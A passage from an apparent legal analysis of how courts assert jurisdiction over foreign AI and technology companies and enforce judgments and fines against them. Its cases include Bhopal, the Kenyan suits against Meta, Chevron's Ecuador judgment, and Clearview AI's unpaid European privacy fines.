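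The most recent change for federal courts came in the US Supreme Court's *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025). Most appeals courts had assumed that the same constitutional limits bound federal and state courts, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. In *Fuld*, Americans hurt in attacks in Israel and the families of those killed relied on a 2019 statute that subjects Palestinian authorities to American courts if they pay attackers or carry out certain activities in the United States. All nine justices upheld the statute. Chief Justice Roberts thought it was enough that the law covered conduct closely related to the United States and raised important questions of foreign policy, according to Howe (2025), in *Court allows lawsuits by U.S. victims of overseas terrorist attacks*. Justice Thomas would have held that the Fifth Amendment sets no limit on how far Congress can extend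 federal jurisdiction abroad.

*Fuld* helps only where a federal statute authorises jurisdiction. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb stresses this limit, and also that the Court did not define how far such jurisdiction can extend. Congress could probably allow federal courts to hear suits against foreign developers whose systems injure people in the United States, but it has not done so. A victim like Nicastro, suing under a state's product liability law, still has to show that the defendant has a connection with that state.

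### A model reached through a website or a download

The MiniMax case shows how a federal claim can make it much easier to bring a foreign company before an American court. A federal procedural rule lets a claimant with a federal claim rely on the company's contacts with the whole country if no single state's courts could try it. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), the judge found that MiniMax's application to register its name as an American trademark was enough at this stage. The studios could use this rule because copyright is federal law. Someone who suffers liver damage after following a chatbot's advice would usually have only state-law claims, which the rule doesn't cover.

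A court that finds enough contacts must also decide whether a trial there would be fair. Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones and Company, Inc. v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025) explains that when publishers sued the AI search company Perplexity in New York, the judge weighed the burden on the company against the interests of the state, the publishers and the court system, and kept the case. Perplexity is an American company, so the burden was lighter than it would be for a start-up in Shanghai.

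The hardest question is whether a website open to everyone targets any particular place. In April 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify could be sued in California over tracking software that it allegedly installed on a Californian's phone while knowing the phone's location, even though it treated customers everywhere the same way. A chatbot firm that records its users' locations and conversations could face the same argument, at least over privacy claims. The Supreme Court has not settled how these principles apply to a foreign AI model, so the answers below are predictions.

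| How the model reached the victim | Injury claim under state law | Claim under federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription that the developer sold to local customers | Court probably has power | Court probably has power |
| Free website with no local advertising | Uncertain, but easier if the firm knowingly collected local users' data | Court probably has power if the firm has many American users or other business there |
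| File that the victim downloaded from another company's site | Court probably lacks power | Uncertain, and may depend on trademarks, partners or promotion in the country |
| Model inside a local company's product | Court has power over the local company but perhaps not the developer | Depends on the developer's dealings with American firms |

The last row is close to Nicastro's case, since the English manufacturer's product also reached him through another company. If the local company has gone bankrupt, the developer may be the only defendant worth suing.

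### The European rule

European courts put more weight on where the victim suffered the harm. Under the EU's main regulation on jurisdiction, a victim can sue a company based in another member state in the courts of the place where the harmful event occurred. In 1976 the Court of Justice interpreted this to mean either the place where the defendant acted or the place where the damage occurred, and let the claimant choose. In 2009 it held that when a defective product causes harm in normal use, the damage occurs where the person was using it. If a German developer's chatbot advises a woman in Lyon to take the wrong drug and it harms her, she can sue in Lyon without proving that the developer targeted France. Nicastro would have had little difficulty suing where he was injured under this rule.

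For most claims against companies outside the EU, however, each member state applies its own rules. Those rules often let courts at the place of damage hear the case too, and French law allows French citizens to sue foreigners in France over events abroad. EU law also lets consumers sue a foreign trader in their own country over a contract if the trader directed its business there. The Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that a trader does not meet that test merely because people in the country can open its website, though local prices, a local phone number or paid search advertising can help to show that it does.

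Some damage has no obvious location. If a chatbot falsely calls a Belgian teacher a criminal and people in twenty countries read the statement, the teacher can sue an EU-based publisher for the whole loss in the courts of the country where their life is centred. In other countries where people read it, the teacher can sue only for the damage done there. That limit gives the teacher less reason to look for a generous court.

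### Sending the case elsewhere: Bhopal

In the United States and several other common-law countries, a court that has power over the defendant can still refuse the case because a court abroad is much better placed to hear it. American lawyers call this doctrine *forum non conveniens*, Latin for "inconvenient forum". The judge first checks that another court is available and adequate, then weighs the location of witnesses and records, the cost of a trial and the public's interest in it. American judges give less weight to a foreign claimant's choice of court than to a local one's.

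The best-known example is the lawsuit over the gas leak that killed thousands of people around a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984. Union Carbide, an American company, owned just over half of the firm that ran the plant. India's government passed a law making itself the victims' sole representative and sued Union Carbide in New York, arguing that Indian courts could not cope with such a large case. Union Carbide defended the Indian courts. In May 1986 Judge John Keenan sent the case to India, where most of the witnesses and records were.

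Keenan required Union Carbide to accept the Indian courts' authority and not to argue that the time for suing had run out. He also required it to pay any final Indian judgment that met basic standards of fairness, but an appeals court removed that condition in 1987. India claimed more than $3 billion. In February 1989 the two sides settled for $470 million, before any court had decided whether the company was liable. More than 570,000 people eventually received compensation, so the original sum came to roughly $820 each.

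It is unclear whether the move to India reduced the victims' compensation, because nobody knows what an American jury would have awarded. In March 1986 American lawyers for some of the victims had provisionally agreed to settle for $350 million, but India's government rejected the deal. At 8 per cent interest, that sum would have grown to about $440 million by 1989, nearly as much as India obtained.

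The civil case reached a result partly because Union Carbide had to appear. The company ignored a separate criminal prosecution in India, and the United States refused to extradite its former chairman, Warren Anderson, who died in Florida in 2014.

Many claims are abandoned after an American court dismisses them for forum non conveniens, meaning that a foreign court is better placed to hear them. In a 1987 survey, the law professor David Robertson found that fewer than 4 per cent of such cases reached trial abroad. Others settled, often for modest sums. The doctrine matters for AI because many leading developers are American. Courts in Delaware or California, where these companies are at home, have general jurisdiction over them but may send a Kenyan or Indian victim's claim back to Kenya or India. EU courts cannot do this when the EU's own rules give them jurisdiction over a company based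 there.

### Which country's law applies

A court may have to decide a case under another country's law. Under EU rules on defective products, the law of the victim's home country usually applies if the company marketed the product there. If the company could not reasonably have foreseen that its product would be sold there, the law of its own country applies instead. French law would therefore usually apply to an American firm that sells a chatbot in France, but it might not apply to a hobbyist abroad whose file ended up in a French product.

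The choice of governing law can decide who wins. Under the law of an EU country, the victim may be able to rely on the product directive's presumptions of a defect, while under Texas law the victim may have to prove a better alternative design, which is difficult without access to the model. Most American courts apply the law of the state or country with the closest connection to the dispute, which leaves the parties more room to argue over the governing law before the court considers the harm.

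### Ignoring the court: Chinese drywall

A defendant who never appears usually loses by *default*. The judge accepts the claimant's allegations about liability, though the claimant normally still has to prove the size of the loss. The judgment holds only if the court had power over the defendant, who can still challenge that power when the claimant tries to collect.

A foreign firm with little to lose in the country can find it cheaper to ignore a lawsuit than to defend it. In an invented example, a victim claims $10 million from a developer. If the developer ignores the case, it will lose, but the victim has only a 20 per cent chance of collecting in the developer's own country, so the average cost to the developer is $2 million. If it appears, it pays lawyers $1.5 million and has a 50 per cent chance of losing. Taking part also makes payment harder to resist, so the victim's chance of collecting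 after a win rises to 60 per cent. The average cost is then $4.5 million. A court can make appearing the cheaper choice by threatening something else the firm values. If ignoring the case also meant losing a market worth $4 million, it would cost $6 million.

A dispute over Chinese plasterboard, or drywall, followed much the same course. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, American builders installed imported boards that gave off sulphur gases and corroded wiring and air conditioners. In 2010 Judge Eldon Fallon in New Orleans ordered the manufacturer, Taishan Gypsum, which had not appeared in court, to pay seven Virginia families about $2.6 million. Taishan then hired lawyers to argue that the court had no power over it. After losing on appeal in 2014, it dismissed the lawyers and failed to attend a hearing about its assets.

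Fallon held Taishan in contempt and barred it and its affiliates from doing business in the United States until it took part in the case. Any company that broke the ban would owe a quarter of its profits for that year. Taishan returned in early 2015 and paid the families, and in 2019 it and related companies settled with other homeowners for $248 million. Taishan belonged to a large state-owned group with other American trade to protect, which helps explain why the ban worked. The same ban would not have put pressure on a company that had already given up on the American market.

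Unlike Taishan, MiniMax appeared in court from the start. It sells its service to paying users around the world and wanted an American trademark, so a default judgment in California might have cost it more than defending the case.

### Suing Meta in Kenya

Three lawsuits in Kenya test whether people in a poorer country can use their own courts against a large American technology company. The first, brought by Motaung, concerns his working conditions at Sama, a Nairobi contractor that reviewed Facebook posts for Meta. In the second, more than 180 moderators allege that they lost their jobs unfairly when Meta ended that work, and AP reported that they are seeking $1.6 billion.

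The third case concerns Facebook's recommendation algorithm. Abrham Meareg's father, a chemistry professor in Ethiopia, was shot dead in November 2021 after Facebook posts identified him as Tigrayan and linked him to a rebel group. Meareg, another Ethiopian named Fisseha Tekle and a Kenyan legal organisation allege that Meta's algorithm promoted hateful posts during the Tigray war and that the company failed to remove them.

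Meta argued that it is a foreign company with no business in Kenya, so the Kenyan Constitution does not bind it and Kenyan courts cannot try it. The moderators' lawyer replied that Facebook has millions of Kenyan users and that Meta pays Kenya's digital services tax. Kenya's Court of Appeal, in *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), rejected Meta's appeals in both cases brought by moderators. It found that Meta was in substance disputing whether Kenyan law applied to the company, not the labour court's power to hear such a case. The court left the most important facts for a full trial, including whether Meta does business in Kenya and whether it employed the moderators. News reports nevertheless described the decision as a ruling that Kenya has jurisdiction over Meta.

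In April 2025, Kenya's High Court refused to dismiss the Ethiopian case, *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025). Meta argued that it was a contract dispute and that Facebook's terms of service send such disputes to courts in the United States. The judge held that the court had power over alleged rights violations by moderators working in Kenya, even if the effects were felt in another country. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) notes that Sama stopped the moderation work three months after the claimants sued. Closing the Nairobi office did not end the case. A company that had never reviewed posts in Kenya would have a stronger argument for dismissal.

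| Case | Filed | Courts let it continue | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Motaung's working conditions | May 2022 | September 2024 | Ruling due in February 2026, postponed |
| Dismissed moderators | March 2023 | September 2024 | Ruling due in February 2026, postponed |
| Posts about the Tigray war | December 2022 | April 2025 | Hearing on new evidence set for 12 November 2026 |

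The labour court postponed its rulings without setting a new date, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). It had earlier refused to pause the dismissed moderators' case while Meta went to Kenya's Supreme Court, The Eastleigh Voice reported. In November 2026 a campaign group was still calling for compensation for the workers, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026). More than four years after Motaung sued, the reported rulings had settled where the cases could continue but not whether Meta owed anyone money.

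Nothias argues in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that a main purpose of Meta's challenge in Motaung's case was to stall. The challenge clearly caused delay, but a company does not need a bad motive to raise an objection that no Kenyan court had settled. The two sides also disagree about why mediation failed in 2023. The moderators' lawyer said that Meta and the contractors kept asking for more time, while DW (2023) reported that the moderators had turned down an offer as too low.

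Kenya's government may not share its judges' willingness to hear these cases. Gathimba argues that the government has effectively taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs. A country that makes it easier to sue foreign firms over local work may lose some of that work to a neighbour where suing is harder.

### How far should courts reach?

The main argument for broad jurisdiction is that many victims would otherwise have no practical way to sue. If a chatbot's bad advice costs someone in Nairobi $20,000 in medical bills, a lawsuit in California could cost several times as much, and the doctors, records and witnesses are in Kenya. The developer can spread the cost of foreign lawsuits over millions of users. It also chose to offer its service in Kenya and can withdraw it.

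The objection is that people should be able to know in advance where they might have to defend themselves. A large company with paying customers in Kenya can expect that it might be sued there. A student who posts a free model on a public website may not know that anyone in Kenya has downloaded it, and cannot afford lawyers in fifty countries. If every download gave a local court power over the developer, small developers might block users in most countries or stop publishing. A rule that gave courts this power only when the developer sold, promoted or knowingly supplied the model in their country would protect the student but still allow lawsuits against Meta.

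A developer may also face conflicting laws, as when one country orders it to keep users' conversations as evidence and another orders it to delete them. Some governments resist foreign orders directly. In 2026 China blocked an EU demand for data under a new regulation against what it considers improper foreign jurisdiction. Such conflicts are a stronger objection to orders that change how a model behaves everywhere than to compensation for one person's injury. A company can pay a Kenyan patient without breaking American law, but it may be unable to obey two contradictory orders about the same model.

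Broad jurisdiction can also expose a company to several lawsuits over the same harm, while narrow jurisdiction can leave no court willing to hear the claim. A Kenyan court might decide that an American developer has too little connection with Kenya, while a Californian court decides that the case belongs in Kenya. Judges can prevent this by sending a claim abroad only if the defendant agrees to appear there, as Judge Keenan did in the Bhopal case.

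## Collecting fines and judgments in another country

The families of the patients killed by the faulty dosing program have a $100 million judgment, but the firm's bank abroad can ignore it. To collect, they have to ask a court in the country where the firm keeps its money to give effect to the judgment, a process called *recognition and enforcement*. They have a reasonable chance because the judgment is for damages. A regulator that had fined the firm $100 million would have almost no chance, because courts nearly everywhere refuse to collect another government's fines.

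### Why courts collect foreign damages but not foreign fines

Most American states have a statute on enforcing foreign judgments for money. The winner files a new lawsuit, but the judge does not reconsider who was at fault. The judge asks whether the foreign courts were impartial, whether they had power over the defendant, and whether the defendant received notice in time to defend itself. The judge can also refuse to enforce the judgment if it offends basic public policy or the winner obtained it by fraud. Otherwise the winner can seize the defendant's property as if an American court had awarded the money. These statutes do not cover judgments for taxes, fines or other penalties.

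The exclusion comes from an old rule that courts do not enforce the penal laws of other states. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court held that a law is penal in this sense if it punishes an offence against the public, and private if it gives a remedy to an injured person. The case involved a New York statute that made company directors personally liable for a company's debts if they signed a false statement about its finances. A lender won a judgment under the statute and tried to collect from a director in Maryland, whose highest court called the law a penalty and refused. The Supreme Court disagreed because the money was going to the lender who had lost it.

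By this test, even a sum meant to punish disobedience may be collectable if it goes to a private person. A French court ordered the San Francisco art publisher Alan Wofsy to pay €2 million for breaching a ban on reproducing photographs of Picasso's works. In 2016 a US federal appeals court ruled that this was not a fine, partly because the money would go to the owner of the photographs. The sum would probably not have been collectable if it had been owed to the French treasury.

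One reason for the rule against collecting foreign fines is that a judge who did so would be carrying out another government's policy. Courts in New York that collected fines for Greece would need a reason not to do the same for Russia. Judges could refuse outrageous fines case by case, as they already do with private judgments. After Google blocked state broadcasters on YouTube, Russian courts ordered it to pay penalties that doubled every week. By October 2024 the total had reached about two undecillion roubles, a 2 followed by 36 zeros. That is more money than exists, so no court outside Russia is likely to collect it in full. Google could not rely only on the rule about fines, because the money would have gone to the broadcasters, but it could still argue that the penalties offended public policy.

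Governments have also made exceptions by treaty. Many countries have agreed to collect one another's taxes, though the United States opted out of that part of the agreement. EU countries also collect many of one another's fines, but no such treaty covers European fines on American companies. The European Data Protection Board's *Study on the enforcement of GDPR obligations* (2023) warned that privacy fines might be unenforceable abroad for this reason. It suggested formal agreements between regulators, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon.

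### The Hague Judgments Convention

The main worldwide treaty for private judgments is the Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, which took effect in September 2023. It requires member countries to enforce one another's judgments in civil and commercial matters without retrying the case, subject to a short list of grounds for refusal. It excludes tax, customs and administrative matters, so regulators cannot use it to collect fines.

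The convention also excludes defamation, privacy, intellectual property and some competition claims, according to *The Hague 2019* by the law firm Stephens Scown. These exclusions matter for AI because they cover claims over a chatbot that falsely calls someone a criminal, a company that builds a database of people's faces, or a developer that copies books to train a model.

Membership is narrow too. Conflict of Laws (2026), a legal news site, counted 33 members in March 2026. They were the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Uruguay, Albania, Montenegro, Andorra (where the convention had not yet taken effect), and the EU with all its member states except Denmark. The United States signed in March 2022 but has not ratified, and China has not signed, so the two countries with the most large AI developers are outside the convention. The convention also covers only lawsuits that began after it was in force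 in both countries.

Even between members, a victim may have trouble enforcing a judgment for physical injury. Suppose a chatbot run by a London developer gives a woman in Lyon dangerous advice about her medicines, and a French court awards her €400,000. One of the convention's tests for injury claims is whether the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country where the court sat. The woman read the advice in France, but the developer trained the model and set up its safeguards in London, and courts have not settled where the act takes place when a chatbot gives advice. Her judgment would be easier to enforce if the developer had a French branch that handled the service, or had argued the merits in France without objecting to the court's jurisdiction.

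The enforcing court may also refuse to enforce damages that exceed the actual loss. The verdict against Tesla, for example, included about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. If claimants had to enforce a verdict like that abroad under the convention, they might collect only the $43 million.

| What the claimant holds | Under the Hague Convention | In the United States |
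|---|---|---|
| Damages for physical injury | Covered, if the foreign court had one of the listed links to the case | Usually enforceable under state law |
| Damages for a privacy breach | Excluded | Possible under state law |
| Damages for defamation | Excluded | Enforceable only if the case meets American standards of free speech |
| Damages for copyright infringement | Excluded | Possible under state law |
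| A regulator's fine | Excluded | Not enforceable |

Where the convention does not apply, each country follows its own rules. Chinese courts generally require a treaty or evidence that the other country would enforce Chinese judgments, and they first enforced an American commercial judgment on the basis of such evidence in 2017. English courts ask whether the defendant was present in the foreign country or agreed to its courts' authority. In 1990 they refused to enforce a Texas judgment of about $15 million for workers injured by asbestos, because the English supplier was not present in the United States and had ignored the case. Rules like England's are partly why ignoring a foreign lawsuit can cost a firm less than defending it.

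### Chevron and the $9.5 billion judgment

Courts also have good reasons to refuse to enforce some private judgments. Texaco drilled for oil in the Ecuadorian Amazon from the 1960s until the early 1990s and left pits of toxic waste. Local residents sued it in New York in 1993. Texaco, which Chevron bought in 2001, wanted the case heard in Ecuador, and an American appeals court agreed in 2002, on condition that the company accept the Ecuadorian courts' authority. In 2011 a court in the town of Lago Agrio ordered Chevron to pay about $18 billion, which Ecuador's highest court reduced to $9.5 billion in 2013. Chevron had almost no assets in Ecuador, so the residents' lawyers had to look for its property in other countries.

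Chevron sued the residents and their American lawyer, Steven Donziger, in New York. In March 2014, Judge Lewis Kaplan found that Donziger and his colleagues had secretly written a report that a court-appointed expert then presented as independent. He also found that they had written at least a large part of the Ecuadorian judgment and promised the Ecuadorian judge $500,000 to sign it. Kaplan barred the defendants from enforcing the judgment in American courts or profiting from it anywhere, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2016.

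Donziger denies the bribery. The main witness against him, a former Ecuadorian judge, had received large payments from Chevron and later admitted that he had lied about some details. But other evidence did not depend on him. The judgment repeated passages from the legal team's unpublished documents, including their mistakes, and an international arbitration tribunal also concluded in 2018 that it had been obtained through fraud.

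If American courts had to enforce every foreign judgment without examining it, Chevron could have lost $9.5 billion to a judgment obtained by fraud. An AI developer might need the same protection against a corrupt court, or against a government that wanted to punish it for what its chatbot said about a president. But the refusal to enforce the judgment also hurt the Ecuadorian residents, few of whom had anything to do with the fraud. Judge Kaplan did not decide whether Texaco had polluted their land, and they have collected nothing from the judgment. In 2018 a Canadian appeals court also refused to let them take the assets of Chevron's Canadian subsidiary, because it was a separate company.

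### Clearview AI and about €100 million in fines

Clearview AI, an American company with an address in New York, copies photographs of faces from public websites. Its software turns each face into numbers so that faces can be compared. A police officer who uploads a photograph of a stranger receives pictures of similar faces, with links to the pages where they appeared. The Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), a British ruling, put the database at tens of billions of images.

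The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a company outside the EU if its use of personal data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people inside it. The United Kingdom kept almost the same rule when it left the EU. Regulators in five countries decided that Clearview had broken these laws and fined it:

| Authority | Date of decision | Fine | Other orders |
|---|---|---|---|
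| Italy | February 2022 | €20m | Stop collecting, delete the data, appoint an EU representative |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.55m (about €9m) | Stop collecting and delete the data |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20m | Stop collecting and delete the data |
| France | October 2022 | €20m | Stop collecting and delete the data |
| France | April 2023 | €5.2m | Imposed because Clearview ignored the earlier order |
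| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5m | Four orders, with further penalties for disobedience |

The fines in the four EU countries total €95.7 million. The Dutch regulator threatened further penalties of up to €5.1 million, which would bring the total to about €101 million, and the British fine would raise it to nearly €110 million. Austria's regulator found that Clearview had acted illegally but did not fine it.

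Solomon and the Italian newsroom IrpiMedia found in April 2025 that Clearview had not paid any of this money and had apparently not deleted Europeans' data. The company did not appeal in the EU, so its guilt is legally settled there. In terms of the earlier formula, the responsible company is known, and the regulators have asserted their power and found a violation. If the chance of enforcement were 1 per cent, the expected loss from the €95.7 million in EU fines would be €957,000.

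The regulators have struggled even to deliver the papers. The Hague Service Convention covers only civil and commercial matters, which may be why Greece used diplomatic channels to serve its fine. Its consulate in New York reported in September 2024 that nobody from Clearview had come to receive the document. Italy also tried through its consulate and got no reply. Its state lawyers recommended hiring an American law firm. The Greek regulator said it could not register its fine for collection because Clearview had no economic activity in Europe.

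Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority, said in 2025 that he was working with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to notify Clearview officially. He suggested that an American judge could order the company to cooperate once it had received notice, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025). Official notice could solve the delivery problem, but the rule against foreign penalties would remain. American law lets the FTC help foreign agencies investigate but not collect their fines. Political support is also doubtful. In August 2025 the FTC's chairman warned American technology companies that they might break US law if they weakened Americans' privacy or security to satisfy European or British rules.

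Europeans might have more success suing Clearview for damages. If 100,000 people each won €500, the €50 million would go to the victims, so an American judge could not dismiss it as a government fine. But the judge would still ask whether a European court had power over a company with no office or customers in Europe. The claimants would also have to convince the judge that the award did not offend American public policy, including its strong protection for using information that people have made public.

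### Clearview's own case

Clearview says it does not owe the fines because European law does not apply to it. After the Dutch decision, its chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, told Reuters that the company had no place of business or customers in the EU and did nothing else that would bring it under the GDPR. He called the decision unlawful and unenforceable (*Clearview AI Fined by Dutch Agency for Facial Recognition Database*, Insurance Journal, 2024).

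Clearview copies publicly visible pictures, and the British tribunal that first heard its case found that its software did not bypass passwords or privacy settings. The company supplies search results to foreign police and security agencies, and argues that those agencies do any monitoring, which is a matter for their governments. On that view, a European order to change the database would indirectly interfere with how the United States or Brazil investigates crime. If all countries could regulate Clearview because their residents' faces appear online, the company might have to follow nearly two hundred sets of rules.

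Clearview also says that it cannot obey an order to delete the data of one country's residents. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said that nobody can tell from a public photograph whether the person is French. This is a fair point about most of the images, since the company estimated in 2022 that only 2 per cent of them included the location where they were taken. But 2 per cent of 10 billion images would be 200 million, and many others come with links to profiles that may reveal where someone lives. Clearview told Hamburg's regulator that it had deleted certain data, so it can apparently remove particular records even if it cannot sort the whole database by country.

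The British case is the only one in which judges have tested these arguments. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against regulators, overturned Clearview's fine. It rejected the company's main argument, that its work did not relate to monitoring people in the United Kingdom, but decided that the law did not cover the activities of foreign police and security agencies.

The Upper Tribunal reversed this ruling in October 2025. It held that the exclusion was about powers EU member states had kept for themselves and did not extend to a private company selling to foreign governments. Clearview was neither a government body nor an agent of one. The judges also held that monitoring includes automatically collecting and sorting data so that somebody can later use it to profile a person, even if no human is watching. The law could apply to Clearview because of its own activities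 or its customers'.

Clearview's lawyers also relied on a principle of English law that Parliament should not normally try to control foreigners outside the country, because doing so is objectionable and futile. The tribunal accepted the principle but held that it applies only when lawmakers have not specified otherwise, and the GDPR expressly regulates companies abroad. The law therefore covers Clearview whether or not Britain can make the company obey it.

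The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's appeal from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes three issues from the written argument of Privacy International, a campaign group supporting the regulator. The judges have to decide whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its work relates to its customers' monitoring, and whether serving foreign governments exempts it. According to the group, Clearview must win the first point to have any chance on the third. Clearview told the court that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). No report of a judgment had appeared by early December.

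If Clearview loses, the case returns to the First-tier Tribunal, which has not yet decided whether the company broke the law or whether the fine was too large. Even if the regulator finally wins, it could collect the fine only from assets in the United Kingdom. Clearview may still have a reason to fight, because annulling the fine would make it easier to return to the United Kingdom. There was some demand for its service there, as British clients ran 721 searches in a free trial between June 2019 and March 2020.

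### The EU's fine on X

The social network X, unlike Clearview, has millions of European users and a subsidiary in Dublin. In December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission found that X's paid blue ticks misled users about which accounts were verified, that its public record of advertisements was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers seeking public data.

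X appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026, alleging that the Commission investigated superficially, made procedural errors and violated X's right to defend itself. Because the Commission imposed the fine, X normally has to pay it or provide a guarantee during the appeal. The Commission can also enforce its decisions through the national courts of EU countries, so it does not need an American judge's help as long as X has money or revenue in Europe.

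In September 2026 the US Justice Department asked to intervene on X's side. The Jerusalem Post's *US clashes with EU over $136 million fine* reported that the department argued the Commission was trying to regulate American companies with no presence or operations in its territory. The department also argued that the Commission had disregarded the corporate veil separating companies from their owners by aiming the fine at Elon Musk and his other companies as well as at X.

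The first argument is weak for X, which serves Europeans through an Irish company. It is stronger for companies that Musk owns but that have no part in running the network. Whom the Commission counts as the provider could matter far more than the €120 million, because the law caps fines at 6 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover. If X alone had a turnover of €2.5 billion, the cap would be €150 million. Including other companies with a further €22.5 billion would raise the cap to €1.5 billion and give the Commission more assets to collect from. In the Commission's defence, EU competition law has long treated companies under common control as one business, partly to stop owners from moving liabilities into an empty subsidiary.

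To intervene, the United States must persuade the General Court that it has an interest in the result. The Commission replied that it has none, because the case does not target any nationality. Even if admitted, the United States could only support what one side is asking for. Washington has more influence outside the courtroom. In December 2025, less than three weeks after the fine, the State Department barred five people from entering the country: Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the law, and four campaigners against online abuse and disinformation.

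### Ofcom and 4chan

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has tried to sanction 4chan, an anonymous message board run from the United States that has no British office and little concern for its reputation. The Online Safety Act covers foreign sites with significant numbers of British users. In October 2025, Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for not answering requests for information, including one for its assessment of the risk from illegal content. It added £100 for each further day without an answer, up to 60 days, for a maximum total of £26,000. Larger fines followed in 2026, mainly because the site did not check its users' ages. 4chan's lawyers have said that it will not pay.

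In August 2025, before the first fine, 4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. They argued that Ofcom's demands violated the American right to free speech and that it had not served its notices lawfully. Ofcom replied that it was immune from the lawsuit as a foreign public body. If Ofcom is right, 4chan cannot get an American court to declare the fines void, even though Ofcom cannot collect them in the United States.

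In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to stop French users from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia, with a penalty for each day of delay. Yahoo asked a court in California to declare the order unenforceable in the United States. The French groups that had obtained the order had never tried to collect the penalty, and in 2006 a federal appeals court dismissed the case without deciding whether the order was enforceable. Some of the judges thought the court had no jurisdiction over the groups, and others thought the dispute was premature.

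Ofcom's fines are too small to justify a lawsuit in the United States, even if one could succeed. Ofcom can also ask British courts to order payment companies to stop serving a site or internet providers to block it. These measures do not depend on the site's cooperation.

### What an uncollected fine still does

A fine that no one can collect abroad is still owed in the country that imposed it. Officials there can seize the company's local assets even if it has no office in the country. For example, if a Greek security firm owes Clearview €500,000 for searches, the Greek authorities may be able to order the firm to pay the state instead. The fine therefore works like a charge for entering that country's market, and its effect depends on how much the company wants to enter.

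Suppose a company owes €95.7 million in fines and access to the European market would be worth €30 million to it. It will stay out and lose the €30 million, and doubling the fines would cost it nothing more. If access were worth €1 billion, it would pay the fines and enter. The fines can cost a company no more than the amount owed or the value of access, whichever is smaller, so they cost nothing to a company that never planned to sell in Europe.

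The British fine probably had almost no effect on Clearview. The company ended its British trial in March 2020, more than two years before the fine, so the fine cannot have driven it out, though bad publicity and the threat of investigations may have contributed. Solomon found that people in the EU could apparently reach its tool only through software that disguises their location. Clearview has since focused on the American government, with reported contracts worth $9 million. It also faces claims at home, where an appeals court has thrown out a settlement with Americans whose facial images it collected.

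Fines can also deter a company's customers, who may be easier to penalise than the company itself. The Dutch regulator warned organisations in the Netherlands that they risked large penalties for using Clearview. That warning matters more to a Dutch police force or shop than Clearview's own unpaid fine does. A published finding that a service is illegal makes it harder for a public body to justify buying it.

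Greek officials told Solomon that the regulator had considered a reprimand but chose the maximum fine to name and shame Clearview, without expecting it to pay. It is hard to know whether the fine deterred anyone. Other companies can see that ignoring four EU regulators has cost Clearview no money so far. Privacy experts told Solomon that PimEyes, a face search engine that reporters believe is registered in Belize, also claims to be outside the regulators' reach.

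Unpaid fines do not normally lead to prison, but some regulators and campaigners now want to pursue the people who run the company. The Dutch regulator has been investigating whether Clearview's directors are personally liable for letting the violations continue. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. Under Austrian law, using personal data unlawfully for gain or to cause harm is a crime punishable by up to one year in prison.

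The length of that sentence could determine where the managers risk arrest. An EU arrest warrant requires an offence with a maximum sentence of at least one year, which the Austrian offence meets, although another EU country could refuse to arrest them if their conduct were not a crime under its own law. The extradition treaty between Austria and the United States requires a maximum of more than one year, which the offence does not meet. Clearview's managers would therefore face little risk of extradition from the United States, but they might be arrested in another EU country such as Italy if Austrian prosecutors obtained a warrant.

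Executives have been arrested while travelling. In January 2017 American agents arrested the Volkswagen manager Oliver Schmidt at Miami airport as he was returning to Germany from a holiday. He was later sentenced to seven years in prison for helping to hide software that cheated emissions tests. Germany does not extradite its citizens outside the EU, so several of his colleagues who faced American charges avoided arrest by staying there. In August 2024 French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, when his plane landed near Paris, in an investigation of crimes committed on the service. Within a month, Telegram announced that it would give authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests.

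Both arrests required prosecutors to open a case and obtain a warrant. A complaint like noyb's is only a request for prosecutors to start that process, and no charges against Clearview's managers had been publicly reported by early December 2026.

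## Companies that cannot pay: limited liability, corporate groups and insurance

If the dosing firm had kept its office and bank account in the same city as the hospitals, the families could still have collected only $30 million of their $100 million. The founders would normally owe nothing, even if they had paid themselves large dividends in better years.

### Limited liability and its exceptions

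The law treats a company as a person separate from its owners. Under *limited liability*, shareholders lose no more than they invested when their company cannot pay. The rule lets thousands of strangers fund a risky business without worrying about one another's debts. Banks that lend to the company can protect themselves by charging more interest or asking the owners for a personal guarantee, but people the company injures had no chance to bargain. The law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman therefore proposed in 1991 that shareholders should pay for the harm their company does to others, in proportion to their holdings.

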